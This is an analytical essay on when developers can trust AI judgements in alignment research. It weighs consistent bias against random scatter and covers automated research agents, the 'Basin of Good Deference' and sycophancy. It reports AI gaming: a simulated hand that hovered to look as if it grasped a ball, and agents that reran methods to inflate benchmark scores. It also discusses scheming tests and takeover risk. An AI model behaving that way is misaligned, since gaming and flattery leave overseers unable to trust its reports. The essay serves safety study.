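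The proof covers only errors that are spread evenly. Suppose raters label every handwritten seven with a bar through it as a one, and make no other mistakes. Perhaps only 5% of all labels are wrong, far below the limit, but the network will still learn to call barred sevens ones, and more data from the same raters won't help. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also tolerated wrong labels that were more often from easily confused classes, so the errors don't have to be completely even. The right label presumably has to remain the most common one for each kind of example that the network can tell apart.

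A shared error of any size shifts the average of numerical ratings, even if it is too small to change which answer most raters prefer.

How much of this error a language model takes on is partly an empirical question, since it learns most of what it knows from text before anyone rates its answers. But researchers have seen the effect in simpler systems. In 2017, they used people's judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball.

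Yudkowsky also notes that wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training can correct. In principle, this applies to research views, because most have right answers. But training can correct a view this way only if the outcome gets into the training data, and for judgements nobody can check, the data contain only ratings.

The case for the steady model is weaker than it first looks, because its error may go unnoticed even if it is simple to describe and should be easy to subtract. The people best placed to describe the error are often the raters, or colleagues with the same education, and they don't see it as an error. If they supply the "known" answers, and both they and the model give a score of 45, the developer will find an offset of zero.

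### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a compelling but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage it. They distinguish this from a case where the developer knows that no solution has been found and can hold off. They also give five reasons why systematic errors may be harder to find in research done by AIs than in human research, which contains them too.

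The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 but only 2 of the other 20. The AI now makes 26 mistakes, and reviewers would miss 18 of them, or 69%, compared with 20% before. The research in this example hasn't become worse, but review has become a poor way to find the remaining mistakes, and the work looks much better than it is.

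AIs also make alien mistakes, which people wouldn't make and so don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. This kind of error is the easiest to correct, because one instruction fixes it once somebody notices. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

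Another reason is that AI research is more correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. These correlations can be complicated, since papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. They can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once, and any offset the developer had measured on earlier models would be useless.

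AIs may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and can't trace how the results depend on one another. Some arguments about superintelligent systems may use concepts that people can't follow, and then nobody can supply a known answer.

These are mostly arguments, not measurements. Bowkis and colleagues point to convincing but false proofs and to models that oversell incomplete work, but somebody caught those errors. They show that models err systematically, but not how many errors go unnoticed. It would help to run one of the experiments they propose, in which one team prompts an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

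The developer could correct every individual result and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example of ten papers that all rest on one theory, suppose the developer starts with a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Treating the papers as independent multiplies the odds against scheming by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If the results are all right or all wrong together, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which leaves the chance at about 33%. Testing the AI on individual papers wouldn't reveal this problem, because the uncertainty stated in each paper can be accurate. Asking the AI to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

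### Whether people can prompt around shared errors

In 2026 Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, made a similar argument to Jan Leike in the comments under Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau wrote that people can trust science because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have great judgement. If one model or a few related ones did most of the work, the field would lose this protection.

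He added that a developer can't isolate the doubtful judgements and check them separately, because they occur in every part of the work, even in choosing which results to plot. He expects such judgements to become less reliable as models surpass human ability, because there will be less human work to learn from and training will rely more on people's preferences.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were worth worrying about. But he expects a period in which AIs do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thinks people can use what they learn to "prompt around the correlated errors". He also thought most of the small judgements don't matter much, though he called models' performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. In reply to Pfau's last point, he said an AI doesn't have to go far beyond human ability to automate alignment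 research at a human level, so developers can collect training data from alignment researchers. The automated researcher would then work out how to go much further.

Prompting around an error is a practical way to correct it, like adding 13 to the score. It should work well for alien mistakes, which look wrong to people once they see them. It won't work where the people evaluating the results make the same mistake as the AI. Data collected from alignment researchers would pass on whatever errors those researchers share. Leaving the next stage to the automated researcher assumes that its remaining errors don't affect its work on that stage.

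Pfau answered that he was more concerned about models becoming good in ways that people can't understand. An AI that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop, as experienced scientists do, a sense of what is productive that nobody can put into words. Developers would have to follow the AI's judgement or give up much of the speed. This also makes correction difficult, because if the AI scores a risk at 45 and its human reviewers say 58, the reviewers can't tell from the disagreement which side is consistently off.

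### Rewarding good reasoning instead of agreeable conclusions

If ratings of conclusions pass on the raters' mistakes, developers could rate something else. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, responds to an objection he calls "garbage in, garbage out" and attributes to Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, John Wentworth. The objection is that people want AIs to do this research because they don't know how to do it, so an AI that learns from their ratings will learn their mistakes. Judging research is easier than doing it, but perhaps not by enough. When Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2021 about how abruptly AI would advance, many people couldn't tell who was right.

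Clymer proposes "training for truth-seeking". Graders would score how an AI responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, rather than whether they agree with its answer. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. They would also train several AIs under slightly different conditions and consult them together. If this worked, an AI that first gave a risk score of 45 could revise it to 58 as it gathered evidence, even though no grader knew the right score.

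This approach depends largely on choosing questions that the graders have no opinion about. Graders with no opinion about student loans will still make mistakes, but different graders will probably make different ones, and scattered errors harm training much less than shared ones. Clymer accepts that this won't remove all bias. For example, a grader who doesn't care about the minimum wage may still generally prefer small government. He argues that the AIs only have to reach better conclusions than people would. That is a reasonable standard if the alternative is human researchers with the same biases, but if Bowkis and colleagues are right, the same bias could be harder to notice in an AI's work.

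One commenter objected that "slop" means work that is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work, not just bad work. The commenter finds that correcting a language model's mathematics takes longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer replied that AIs trained to look for subtle mistakes will find them, to the extent that people can identify the mistakes during training. That qualification concedes a lot, because the mistakes that people can't identify are the ones that make deference risky.

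Another commenter doubted that good reasoning habits would carry over from tasks people know how to grade to original research. An AI may be able to tell the two apart unless the developer hides a great deal of existing knowledge from it, and hiding that much could make the AI much less useful as a researcher. Its errors on test cases might then differ from its errors on the cases that matter. For example, it could weigh evidence carefully about student loans and still tell alignment researchers what they want to hear.

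Clymer proposes to test this by withholding everything published after 2020 from the AIs, then checking whether they make better forecasts than people and discover the main results of later research. He doesn't claim that an AI already pursuing another goal, such as maximising approval, would remain truth-seeking, and he thinks developers need separate research to rule out such goals.

### Testing an AI where someone knows the answer

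Bowkis and colleagues also look for test questions that resemble hard research judgements but have known answers. They suggest research projects that finished after the AI's training cutoff, and tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes several more detailed proposals, again assuming the AI isn't scheming.

One proposal is to test the AI on another field in which people have already done the work, such as string theory. The developer would remove the later results from the AI's training data, or train a new AI only on older data, and then see how far it progressed by itself. Greenblatt expects this to be the most thorough kind of test, but it would take a lot of effort to set up. He also thinks strategic decisions depend more on alignment than success in such a field does, and they are harder to test on historical examples.

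A second proposal is for the developer to ask the AI to reproduce or improve on unpublished research. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research organisation, both have conceptual work that they never released, so an AI can't have seen it. The drawback is that this work contains a few researchers' conclusions, which nobody has confirmed. An AI that reproduced MIRI's conclusions would show that it can reason like MIRI's researchers, including about anything they got wrong.

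Greenblatt recognises the danger that a developer who keeps adjusting an AI to do well on human-judged tests may end up with an AI that imitates human judgement, errors included. His third proposal, to weaken the supervision on purpose, is meant to detect this. The developer trains models with raters who are less skilled, have less time or see only shorter tasks, and then evaluates those models with the best supervision available.

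Suppose novices score risks 20 points lower than experts do. If a model trained on the novices' ratings scores risks 18 points lower than the experts, the training method has passed on 90% of the novices' error. If a second method produces a model that scores only 4 points lower, it has passed on 20%. Now suppose the developer trains on the experts' own ratings, which are 13 points too low. If the same proportions hold, the first method will leave an error of about 12 points and the second about 3. The developer has a reason to choose the second method even without knowing that the experts' ratings are too low.

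The same proportions may not hold, though. A model trained on experts' writing can correct a novice's mistakes, because the correct answers are in its training data. That data contains no correction for a mistake that all the experts make. The test with novices would therefore tend to make a training method look safer than it is.

Greenblatt also suggests keeping sufficiently different sets of tests, so that a developer can improve an AI against one set and use another to check whether the improvement is real. Otherwise, a developer who retrains the steady model until it scores the older models correctly will find zero offset on those models, whether or not it still misjudges the new one. Greenblatt expects tests like these to give decent guidance but not high assurance. They depend on human labour and good taste, and he thinks they would probably be a huge mess if a developer had only a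 few months.

### What changes when there is a benchmark

Correction works much better when a measurement can contradict the AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied such a case in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time and receiving scores on three to five benchmarks.

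For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. The top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the automated audits. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

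The agents held consistent research views, which the benchmarks could correct. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, the dominant one in the literature. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with one technique and switched to another when it scored better. Without a score, they would have had much less reason to switch, and their agreement on the first technique might have looked like good evidence for it.

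For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

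Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those an agent reran the same method hoping for a higher score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues are only partly right that the work is relatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. People selected the benchmarks, a language model grades some of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and scored the audits of the small models. An error that these graders share with Claude Opus 4.8 could survive the whole process. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to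 supervise.

The study also shows how a consistent error can pass a check on individual cases. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. In all ten cases, the reported method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so none of the methods was rejected, but ten drops out of ten are hard to explain by chance. The pattern was visible because the study had ten comparable cases with measured scores. Developers rarely have such data for a question like which research direction to fund.

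### Whether a developer would apply the correction

Even a known offset only helps if developers correct for it. None of this research measures whether they would, but there are reasons to doubt it. Adding 13 points to a reading of 45 could force a developer to hold back a model it could otherwise release. Greenblatt worries that developers are biased towards continuing to build more capable systems, with safety as a possible excuse. A developer with that bias could easily argue that the older models weren't comparable, so the correction didn't apply this time. Bowkis and colleagues add that people who have to review large amounts of AI work quickly are more likely to miss mistakes.

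A correction can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted most papers and Opus 5.5 rejected most of them. A laboratory that had learned to distrust Opus 4.6's approvals, and still did so after switching to Opus 5.5, would make a harsh reviewer even harsher.

The developer can reduce both problems by writing down the correction and when it applies before asking for the score, and by rerunning the test cases whenever the model or prompt changes. Retesting uses up cases with known answers, because cases that the developer has published or used in training no longer provide a clean test of the next model.

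## How the decision at stake changes which error is worse

Mean squared error treats a score that is 13 points too high the same as one that is 13 points too low, but the two errors can lead a developer to different decisions. Suppose the developer releases any model that scores below 50 and holds back the rest. The proposed model has a true score of 58, so the developer should hold it back. A reading of 71 leads to that decision, but a reading of 45 leads to a release.

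The steady model always gives 45, while the scattered model's readings centre on 58. The two have the same mean squared error but lead to unsafe releases at very different rates.

### A release threshold of 50

A developer who relies on the steady model releases the unsafe model every time. A developer who relies on a single reading from the scattered model releases it only if that reading is more than 8 points too low, which happens about 27% of the time. The mean of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 3.25, so it falls below 50 and leads to a release less than 1% of the time.

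The comparison changes for more dangerous models. The table shows how often the developer would release a model at each of four true scores. Its figures hold if the steady model's readings are always 13 points too low and the scattered readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

| True score | Steady model | One scattered reading | Mean of 16 scattered readings | Lowest of 10 scattered readings |
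|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (safe) | 100% | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 58 | 100% | 27% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 70 | 0% | 6% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 80 | 0% | 1% | under 0.1% | 10% |

The steady model leads to wrong decisions only when the true score is between 50 and 63, where it does so every time. A single scattered reading can let through a model at any level of risk, although this becomes rarer as the risk rises. A developer who could take only one reading and worried mainly about extremely dangerous models would be safer relying on the steady model.

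The direction of a consistent error matters too. If the steady model's scores were 13 points too high, the developer would never release an unsafe model, but would hold back safe ones with true scores from 37 to 50.

### Keeping the most convenient answer

The last column of the table shows what happens when the developer asks ten times and keeps the lowest score. The chance that all ten readings of the proposed model are 50 or higher is 0.73<sup>10</sup>, or about 4%, so the developer releases it 96% of the time. If the developer averaged the same ten readings instead, it would release the model less than 3% of the time.

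The lowest of ten readings averages 38, 20 points below the true score. Although the model itself has no bias, the developer introduces a larger bias than the steady model's by picking the lowest reading.

This can happen without any dishonesty. A researcher who gets a reading of 61 might decide that the prompt was unclear, rewrite it and ask again. If the rewriting makes no real difference, the researcher will need fewer than four attempts on average to get a reading below 50. The steady model offers some protection because repeating the question produces another 45. But a developer who dislikes its answer can still substantially reword the question or switch models.

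Noise is therefore safe only if the developer decides how many answers to collect and how to combine them before seeing any. The rule also has to be sensible, since a developer could commit in advance to keeping the lowest of ten. If all ten answers had to be below 50, the developer would almost never release the proposed model, but would also hold back a model with a true score of 40 about 92% of the time.

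Choosing among candidates causes the same problem. If a developer trains ten models that all have a true score of 58, scores each once and picks the lowest, the winner's score will again average 38. That score is misleading even though the developer had a good reason to compare the models and didn't improperly discard any readings. Scoring the winner again solves this, because the new readings played no part in the choice and will average 58. Fresh readings from the steady model would still be 45.

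### One irreversible decision or many small ones

Errors matter less when a developer makes many small decisions and soon sees the results. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI how long each of 100 experiments will run, and each really takes 58 hours. If the AI always answers 45, the laboratory's budget will be 1,300 hours short. If the answers scatter around 58 with a standard deviation of 13, the total will typically be off by only 130 hours. The laboratory could use either AI, though, because after a few experiments it would notice the consistent shortfall and add 13 hours to each remaining estimate.

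When a decision is irreversible, feedback comes too late to correct an error. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that some actions, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government, may be too risky or costly to try out as tests. Developers would have to judge from safer tasks how an AI will handle them. Bowkis and colleagues similarly conclude that AIs must perform fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They say developers can train for this either by using easier tasks and relying on the skill carrying over, or by improving the feedback on the hard tasks, for example by splitting them into parts that people can check.

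For a single irreversible decision about a model near the threshold, the average of many scattered readings is much safer than the steady model's judgement. But over many such decisions, the mistakes don't cancel as the experiment times did, because holding back a safe model doesn't undo the harm from releasing an unsafe one. With 16 readings per model, a developer who assesses 100 models with a true score of 58 has about a 50% chance of releasing at least one. Taking 64 readings per model would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 10,000. So a developer who faces more irreversible decisions should take more readings for each one.

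### Errors that add up over generations

AIs that help build and assess their successors can also pass on their errors. If each AI in a series estimates how much riskier its successor is than itself, then adds this to the score it received from its own predecessor, the errors add up. Nobody has measured how large these errors would be, so the figures here are only illustrative.

In one series, every AI understates the increase in risk by 1 point. In the other, the AIs' estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After *n* steps, the total error is *n* points in the first series and typically 3√*n* points in the second.

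| Steps | Consistent error of 1 per step | Independent scatter of 3 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 36 | 36 | 18 |

In general, the total error from a consistent error of *b* per step matches the typical total from a scatter of *s* per step after (*s*/*b*)² steps. If the consistent error is a third the size of the scatter, a developer who tested both kinds of AI on one step would prefer the consistent one, but would regret that choice if the series ran for much longer than nine steps.

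The scattered series depends on each AI making a fresh mistake. That is a strong assumption, because an AI that selects its successor's training data or rates the successor's answers will probably pass on some of its tendencies. In the extreme case, the first AI makes a random error and every later one repeats it, so the typical total after nine steps would be 27 instead of 9. The error would still vary randomly across the possible first AIs, but it would be consistent within the series that the developer actually starts.

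### The Basin of Good Deference

Nothing in these series corrects earlier mistakes. Greenblatt hopes that a real series of AIs would correct them, and he calls the condition for this the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are more so. The first AIs therefore wouldn't have to be perfect.

The idea extends an older argument by Paul Christiano about corrigible AIs, which let people correct them and help with the correction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his point that even an AI that only roughly knows what its overseer wants can know that the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one. It would therefore try to build successors that come closer to what the overseer wants. In Greenblatt's version, the AIs must be corrigible and must also judge well which changes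 are improvements and avoid disastrous decisions along the way.

He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says its workings are unclear and it might be very hard to reach. If it doesn't exist, he thinks developers could defer to AIs only on tasks other than improving deference itself, and would need a different long-term plan. He also expects that staying in the basin will take research beyond what it takes to make AIs more capable. This extra work could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If the first AIs are good enough, he tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over competitors.

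Greenblatt doesn't model the process mathematically, but a small change to the series above shows how repair could limit error. Suppose each AI removes a fifth of the error it inherits before adding its own. The consistent error then levels off at 5 points, because a fifth of 5 is the 1 point that each step adds. The typical scattered error also levels off at 5. With enough repair, both kinds of error can start large and recur in later steps without growing indefinitely.

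### Which errors the process would repair

This calculation assumes each AI knows which direction the truth lies in. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* questions a similar assumption about people's values. An overseer may have mistaken preferences about how to revise their own views, such as wanting advisers who agree with them or not wanting to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. An AI that faithfully helped this overseer could preserve those mistakes.

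One commenter replies that a broad basin probably exists if people are careful, though it may be thin in some directions. A system could look for errors using "its current best guess at what constitutes mistakes-in-reasoning" and remove them faster than it adds new ones. The commenter thinks that people are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of reasoning than about particular questions of value, and that experience shows which principles work.

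This reply is plausible for principles that experience can test, but weaker for standards of research judgement that nobody can test before a decision is due. None of these writers separates consistent error from scatter, but the distinction suggests which errors AIs could repair. Scatter should be the easiest to repair, because an AI can average it away without knowing the right answer. AIs could also repair a consistent error about a fact if an experiment contradicts it and they accept the result.

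A consistent error about how to judge research is harder to fix, because the AI uses the same judgement to decide what needs fixing. For example, an AI that puts too much trust in an honesty test will choose successors that score well on it. If those successors have also learned to trust the test, each generation will seem more honest than the last, whether or not it is.

Suppose, for example, that every AI treats a risk score that is 13 points too low as correct, and moves its successor's scores a fifth of the way towards that standard. If the scores start with no error, they will be about 12 points too low after ten generations. If they start 30 points too low, they will improve to about 15 points too low. A developer who saw that improvement might conclude that the AIs were in the basin, although in both cases the scores are converging on a value 13 points too low.

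*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* gives another reason for doubt. It compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests would reveal leaks and poor handling, but the builders would need a good theory of waves and corrosion to predict the rest. For an AI, the storm comes after it has run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its aims. According to the essay, testing is likely to fix the visible problems and then stop helping. An AI that helps with the tests has to guess how it will behave under the new conditions, just as the researchers do.

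The author accepts that each problem found improves the chances somewhat, but thinks these gains soon level off and calls the approach nearly certain to fail. The author reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test and appear later, and admits that this method could exaggerate the danger by including very unlikely flaws. The essay is mainly about an AI's goals. Its argument seems to apply to research judgement too, though less strongly where later experiments can still expose a mistake.

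### The case for early handoff

Despite these doubts, Greenblatt favours handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. He thinks more capable AIs are more likely to be schemers and harder to oversee. Waiting for smarter AIs would also save little time, because AIs as able as top human experts might already work more than 30 times faster than people, and most of the delay would come from the months people need to make the handoff safe. Once in charge, the AIs could use their speed to decide whether to build and trust something more capable.

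*Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises how Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen develop this into a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would stop making its AIs generally more capable once they were capable enough for handoff, then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to scale up too quickly and hand over too late. They say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even under their plan, because the plan assumes so little time for safety work.

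Greenblatt argues that AIs don't need especially good judgement to do safety research, which matters because the wide disagreement among safety researchers suggests that good judgement is hard to achieve. He thinks the judgement of any of four people with very different views, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would probably be good enough. Poor judgement within this range might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't expect it to raise the risk greatly if the AIs have a moderate amount of time. He adds that plans relying on human researchers face the same problem, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer those plans.

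This reply is more convincing for some decisions than for others. If AIs are consistently wrong about which research direction is promising, they may only waste time, and they can change course when results disappoint. But a consistent error about whether a successor is safe could lead to a decision that nobody can reverse. Greenblatt accepts that worse judgement could mean taking unnecessary risks, but thinks some caution might mostly prevent this. In the release example, if the threshold were lowered from 50 to 30, the steady model would approve only models with true scores below 43. This works because the 20-point margin is larger than the 13-point error, but a developer who doesn't know the size of the error can't be sure of choosing a large enough margin. Greenblatt also notes that telling AIs to be cautious doesn't help if their judgement is bad enough.

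Comparing AIs with human experts also leaves out errors that no human expert makes. Greenblatt suggests that training could give AIs biases of their own, much as evolution may have given people a tendency towards motivated reasoning. He doesn't know what these biases would be, so even if human experts with very different views would all do well enough, that is weak evidence that AIs with these biases would too.

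Greenblatt's best answer is that researchers can run experiments on an AI's judgement that they can't run on a person's. They could give copies of an AI different ways of weighing evidence, restrict what each copy knows, and see which makes the most accurate predictions. This would give them an independent check on the standard they use to correct the AI's judgement. But Greenblatt concedes that it may be hard to create test questions similar enough to the real ones. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its writers agrees that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

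A developer with time for only a few such experiments should probably test how an AI judges its successors before testing its views on particular research questions. A later AI may correct a mistaken view about one experiment, but only if it can recognise the mistake.

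## Whether stable views show understanding or rigidity

A developer who can't check a research view can still see whether the model sticks to it. A model that gives the same risk score after every rewording and every objection may understand the question, or it may have only learned to repeat that score, and the developer can't tell which from the consistency alone.

### Why understanding should make a view stable

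The argument that stability is a good sign goes back to Plato. In the *Meno* (97–98), Socrates says that someone who has a true opinion about which road leads to Larissa, but has never travelled it, guides travellers just as well as someone who knows the way. He says people still value knowledge more than true opinion because knowledge lasts. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless their owners tied them down. People tie down a true opinion by working out why it is true, which turns it into knowledge.

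The same could apply to a model that recommends one of four experiments. If it recommends the experiment only because most papers do, it has nothing to check an objection against. But if it has worked out that only this experiment can separate two rival explanations, it can check whether an objection affects that reason, and keep its recommendation if not.

Around 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if further information would hardly change it. He measured resilience as 1 minus the largest change that any of a chosen set of facts would cause. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which could be biased to any degree. The estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate rises to 50.5% for the first and 92% for the second. If those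 ten heads are the only fact in the set, the resilience is 0.995 for the first coin and 0.58 for the second.

How resilient a view is depends on which new facts it is tested against. Suppose 1,000 tosses support the estimate that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If we learn that someone replaced the coin with a two-headed one this morning, those tosses are no reason to keep the estimate. Understanding should therefore make a view stable against irrelevant or weak considerations, but not against decisive ones.

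### Other causes of stability

Plato argues that understanding makes a view stable. A developer has to infer understanding from stability, but several other things can also make a view stable.

- The training data may be one-sided. If nearly every text about a safety method praises it, a model will probably praise it too, however the developer words the question.
- The model may have memorised the answer. It will then survive a rewording, but the model may also repeat it when someone alters the question so that a different answer is right.
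- The model may follow a fixed heuristic, such as preferring the better-known method. Its choice will stay the same until a change in the question affects which method is better known.
- The developer may have trained the model to insist on its answers when users disagree.

A developer can expose a memorised answer or a heuristic fairly easily by changing the question in a way that should change the answer, and checking whether it does. One-sided data is harder to detect, because the developer has often read the same texts and may not know what the other side would have said.

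### How much stability should raise confidence

The strength of the evidence depends on how often models that don't understand a question are stable anyway. Suppose that 95% of models that understand a question give stable views on it, and so do 60% of those that don't. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that a particular model understands, and then finds that its view is stable, the chance becomes

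$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.60}\approx 0.61$$

An unstable view would have lowered the chance of understanding to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. With these figures, instability is much stronger evidence against understanding than stability is for it. Stability is even weaker evidence if the test is too easy. At temperature zero, almost any model will repeat its answer to an identical prompt, so passing that test should leave the chance close to 50%.

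Now suppose the developer also presents a decisive argument against the view. Models that understand revise correctly in 90% of cases, and models that don't in 30%. If the tests are independent for both kinds of model, a model that passes both has a chance of understanding of

$$\frac{0.95\times0.90}{0.95\times0.90+0.60\times0.30}\approx 0.83$$

This result depends a good deal on the independence assumption. Models that are stable because they are rigid should revise less often than other models that don't understand the research question. If only 10% of stable models without that understanding revised correctly, passing both tests would raise the chance that a model understands the question to 93%. But some models may do well on both tests through a general skill, such as careful reading, without understanding the question. If half of the stable models that don't understand it revised correctly,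 the chance would be only 74%.

Nobody has measured these rates for research judgements, but the example still shows that a developer learns more from seeing whether a model changes its view for a good reason than from watching it repeat the view.

### Four ways to combine stability and responsiveness

Responsiveness means changing a view when given a good reason to, and only then. A model can be either stable or responsive without being both. The table gives invented figures for how often four models change their answers in three situations.

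| Model | After a rewording | After disagreement without a reason | After a decisive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3% | 3% | 90% |
| Dogmatist | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Yields to any pushback | 3% | 85% | 90% |
| Varies at random but heeds evidence | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Rewording the question can't separate the expert from the dogmatist or from the model that yields. Two other tests together are enough to identify the expert. A decisive argument exposes the dogmatist, who keeps the same view despite it. Disagreement without a reason then separates the expert from the model that yields, because only that model changes its answer.

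The random model changes its answer 40% of the time for no reason, so it would seem to yield to pressure if the developer tested only how it responds to disagreement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, corrected for this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection and subtracting the changes that still occurred. Those changes reached 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on long arithmetic problems.

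The expert is clearly the best of the four to defer to. The random model may be second best, because a developer can give it the relevant evidence and then average many answers. The dogmatist is useful only while it happens to be right. The model that yields may be the most misleading, because a developer who objects to answers they dislike will get their own opinion back and may think the model reached it independently.

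### A steady 60% and a verdict that flips

A model can also look unstable because of how the developer asks. Suppose a model is 60% confident that experiment A is better than experiment B. It might answer "60%" every time the developer asks for a probability, but when the developer insists on a verdict, it might choose A in 60% of samples and B in 40%, even though its underlying view may not have changed.

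A model that always gives A a 60% chance of being the better choice is more useful than one that picks A 60% of the time and B otherwise. A developer can see from one of the first model's answers that the choice is close, but would need about 92 verdicts from the second to estimate the 60% to within 10 points. If the 60% is accurate, a developer who always chooses A will be right in 60% of such cases, while one who follows a single random verdict each time will be right in only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A majority vote over many verdicts would recover the better choice but make it look much more certain than it is.

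However, a model might state "60%" regardless of how likely its answer is to be right. The developer can check this on questions with known answers, where about 60% of the answers given with that confidence should be right. How often a model gives a verdict may also differ from the confidence it states. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four signals of confidence in the same conversations and found that they moved differently. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same. The probability the model assigned to the text of its answer often rose on the same turns. When the model was asked to judge whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" barely moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer.

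A steady 60% can also be resilient or fragile, like the 50% for the two coins. A developer could ask the model how confident it would be if a particular small experiment failed. If its confidence would drop to 20%, it is probably worth running that experiment before committing a team to A. If it would stay near 60%, the experiment wouldn't help with the choice.

### Judges that repeat a biased verdict

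Psychologists who design tests distinguish test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a judge scores the same item, from validity, which is whether the judge measures what it should. In the standard theory, low reliability limits validity because a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two runs. GPT-4o-mini's rankings of research papers correlated at only 0.363 between runs, so a single run could correlate with the papers' true quality at no more than about 0.60. A reliability near 1 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee any validity.

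Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges from nine providers. The judges compared pairs of responses. The researchers tested 16 of them for both reliability and position bias, measuring the bias by showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would favour each position half the time, so the bias is how far a judge's rate is from one half.

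Two judges had both a reliability above 0.95 and a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A developer who repeated the same comparisons would have found almost no inconsistency in either.

The judges ran at temperature zero, so their high reliability is unsurprising. Norman and colleagues go too far when they describe the most reproducible judges as among the least valid. That description fits Qwen 3 8B, which had the third-lowest agreement with the objectively correct answers to JudgeBench's questions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was near the middle of the group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and the second-highest agreement. So some judges with reliability near 1 judged well and others judged badly.

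Position bias is also one of the easier consistent errors to find, because you can swap two responses and check whether the verdict changes without knowing which response is better. A judge that undervalued every unconventional research proposal would pass that test.

### How often unanimous answers are right

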